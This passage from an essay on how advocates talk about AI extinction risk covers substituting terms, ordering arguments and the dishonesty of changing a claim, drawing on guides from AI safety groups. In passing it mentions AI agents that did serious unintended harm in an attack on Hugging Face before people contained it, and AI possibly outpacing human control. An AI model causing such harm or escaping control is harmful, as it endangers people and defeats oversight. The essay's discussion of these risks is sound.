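| Changing the claim | Tells her he is only worried about unreliable products | As soon as she learns what he believes |

Адapting the vocabulary to an audience doesn't have to soften the message. *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, recommends "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" in place of "existential risk". "Human extinction" is plainer and far more alarming, since a newcomer may not know what "existential" means here. It is also narrower, because it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects.

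The phrase "worst-case outcomes" can weaken the claim, because to a product manager the worst case may be a lawsuit. An advocate who follows advice to substitute terms could make the claim either much clearer or much weaker. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety* suggests "very advanced AI", which a manager could easily take to mean the model her company released last month. To find out whether a substitute has changed the claim, the advocate can ask the manager to describe the danger in her own words.

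**Changing the order** of the arguments is common even among blunt speakers. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* tells supporters to start with what AI can do today, then cover near-term concerns, and leave longer-term risks for last. The researcher in the example has no reason to object if she hears the whole case before she decides anything. But she might be called away after ten minutes, thinking he had only wanted to discuss reward design. He could prevent this by saying at the start, "I think this could end very badly, and I'd like to begin with a technical reason."

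Leaving out the conclusion that AI could cause human extinction is sometimes harmless. A manager has good reason to test whether a purchasing agent obeys a stop order, whether or not AI could ever kill anyone. The researcher's case is different because she is giving months of work to the project. If its website later describes her as helping to prevent human extinction, she could fairly say that nobody asked her about that. The omission also becomes a lie if she asks the person recruiting her whether anything else worries him and he says no.

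Changing the claim misleads the listener even if the substitute is true. The advocate may well believe that badly designed rewards make products unreliable, and he can offer that as a separate reason to do the work. But he deceives her if he presents it as what worries him. He would also mislead other people if he counted her among those who accept the risk of extinction. García Martínez gives a practical reason to avoid this. Lawmakers compare notes, so an advocate who changes the message for one of them will lose that person's trust. Researchers who share an office also compare notes.

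Ruthenis's rule of thumb is that a plan should still work if everyone learns the reasoning behind it. An advocate who follows it can change the order in which they present their points, since telling the audience about this wouldn't spoil anything, but can't change what they claim.

### Opening with extinction in 2026

Hobbhahn objected to bluntness because academics took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. ControlAI's guide for supporters similarly warns of "sounding like you've been reading too much science fiction". García Martínez mentions extinction almost at once, but she relies on other people's authority to do it. Cautious and blunt advocates therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. They all think the bare claim needs support, and they differ mainly on how long to wait before making it.

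The wait became harder to justify in 2026. Hobbhahn thought listeners suspected him of seeking attention, but by the autumn people who build the technology were giving the same warning. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote publicly that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that developers of superintelligence think it may kill everyone before the decade ends. A manager at an AI company who hears this warning from an advocate has probably already heard it from a colleague.

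Academics may be different, since one told Field and colleagues in 2025 that the subject still invited ridicule. Hobbhahn's other explanation for the poor reception was that listeners couldn't see how today's software could lead to everyone's death, and the year's news does little to show them. The attack on Hugging Face helps a little, because AI agents did serious harm that their developers hadn't intended. But a sceptic can reply that people discovered and contained the attack, so the advocate still has to explain why they might fail next time.

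The politicians who spoke most urgently didn't always use the bluntest words. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". His central principle, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he also said the UK's AI Security Institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Soares objects to hedging that leaves out the fear. This kind is consistent with his advice because it makes clear both what the institute fears and how sure it is.

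An advocate can also warn bluntly without proposing the most drastic remedy. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and called for a worldwide ban. A manager may reject the ban and still want to hear about the danger, so it helps to present the two separately.

Nobody appears to have repeated Hobbhahn's conversations since the summer of 2026, so we can only guess how academics would react now. At least with someone at an AI company, it seems reasonable to state the conclusion and the reason for it in the first minute: "I think there's about a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone, because of how we train it. Can I show you the problem?" The listener then knows what the conversation is about and can dispute the number or the reason.
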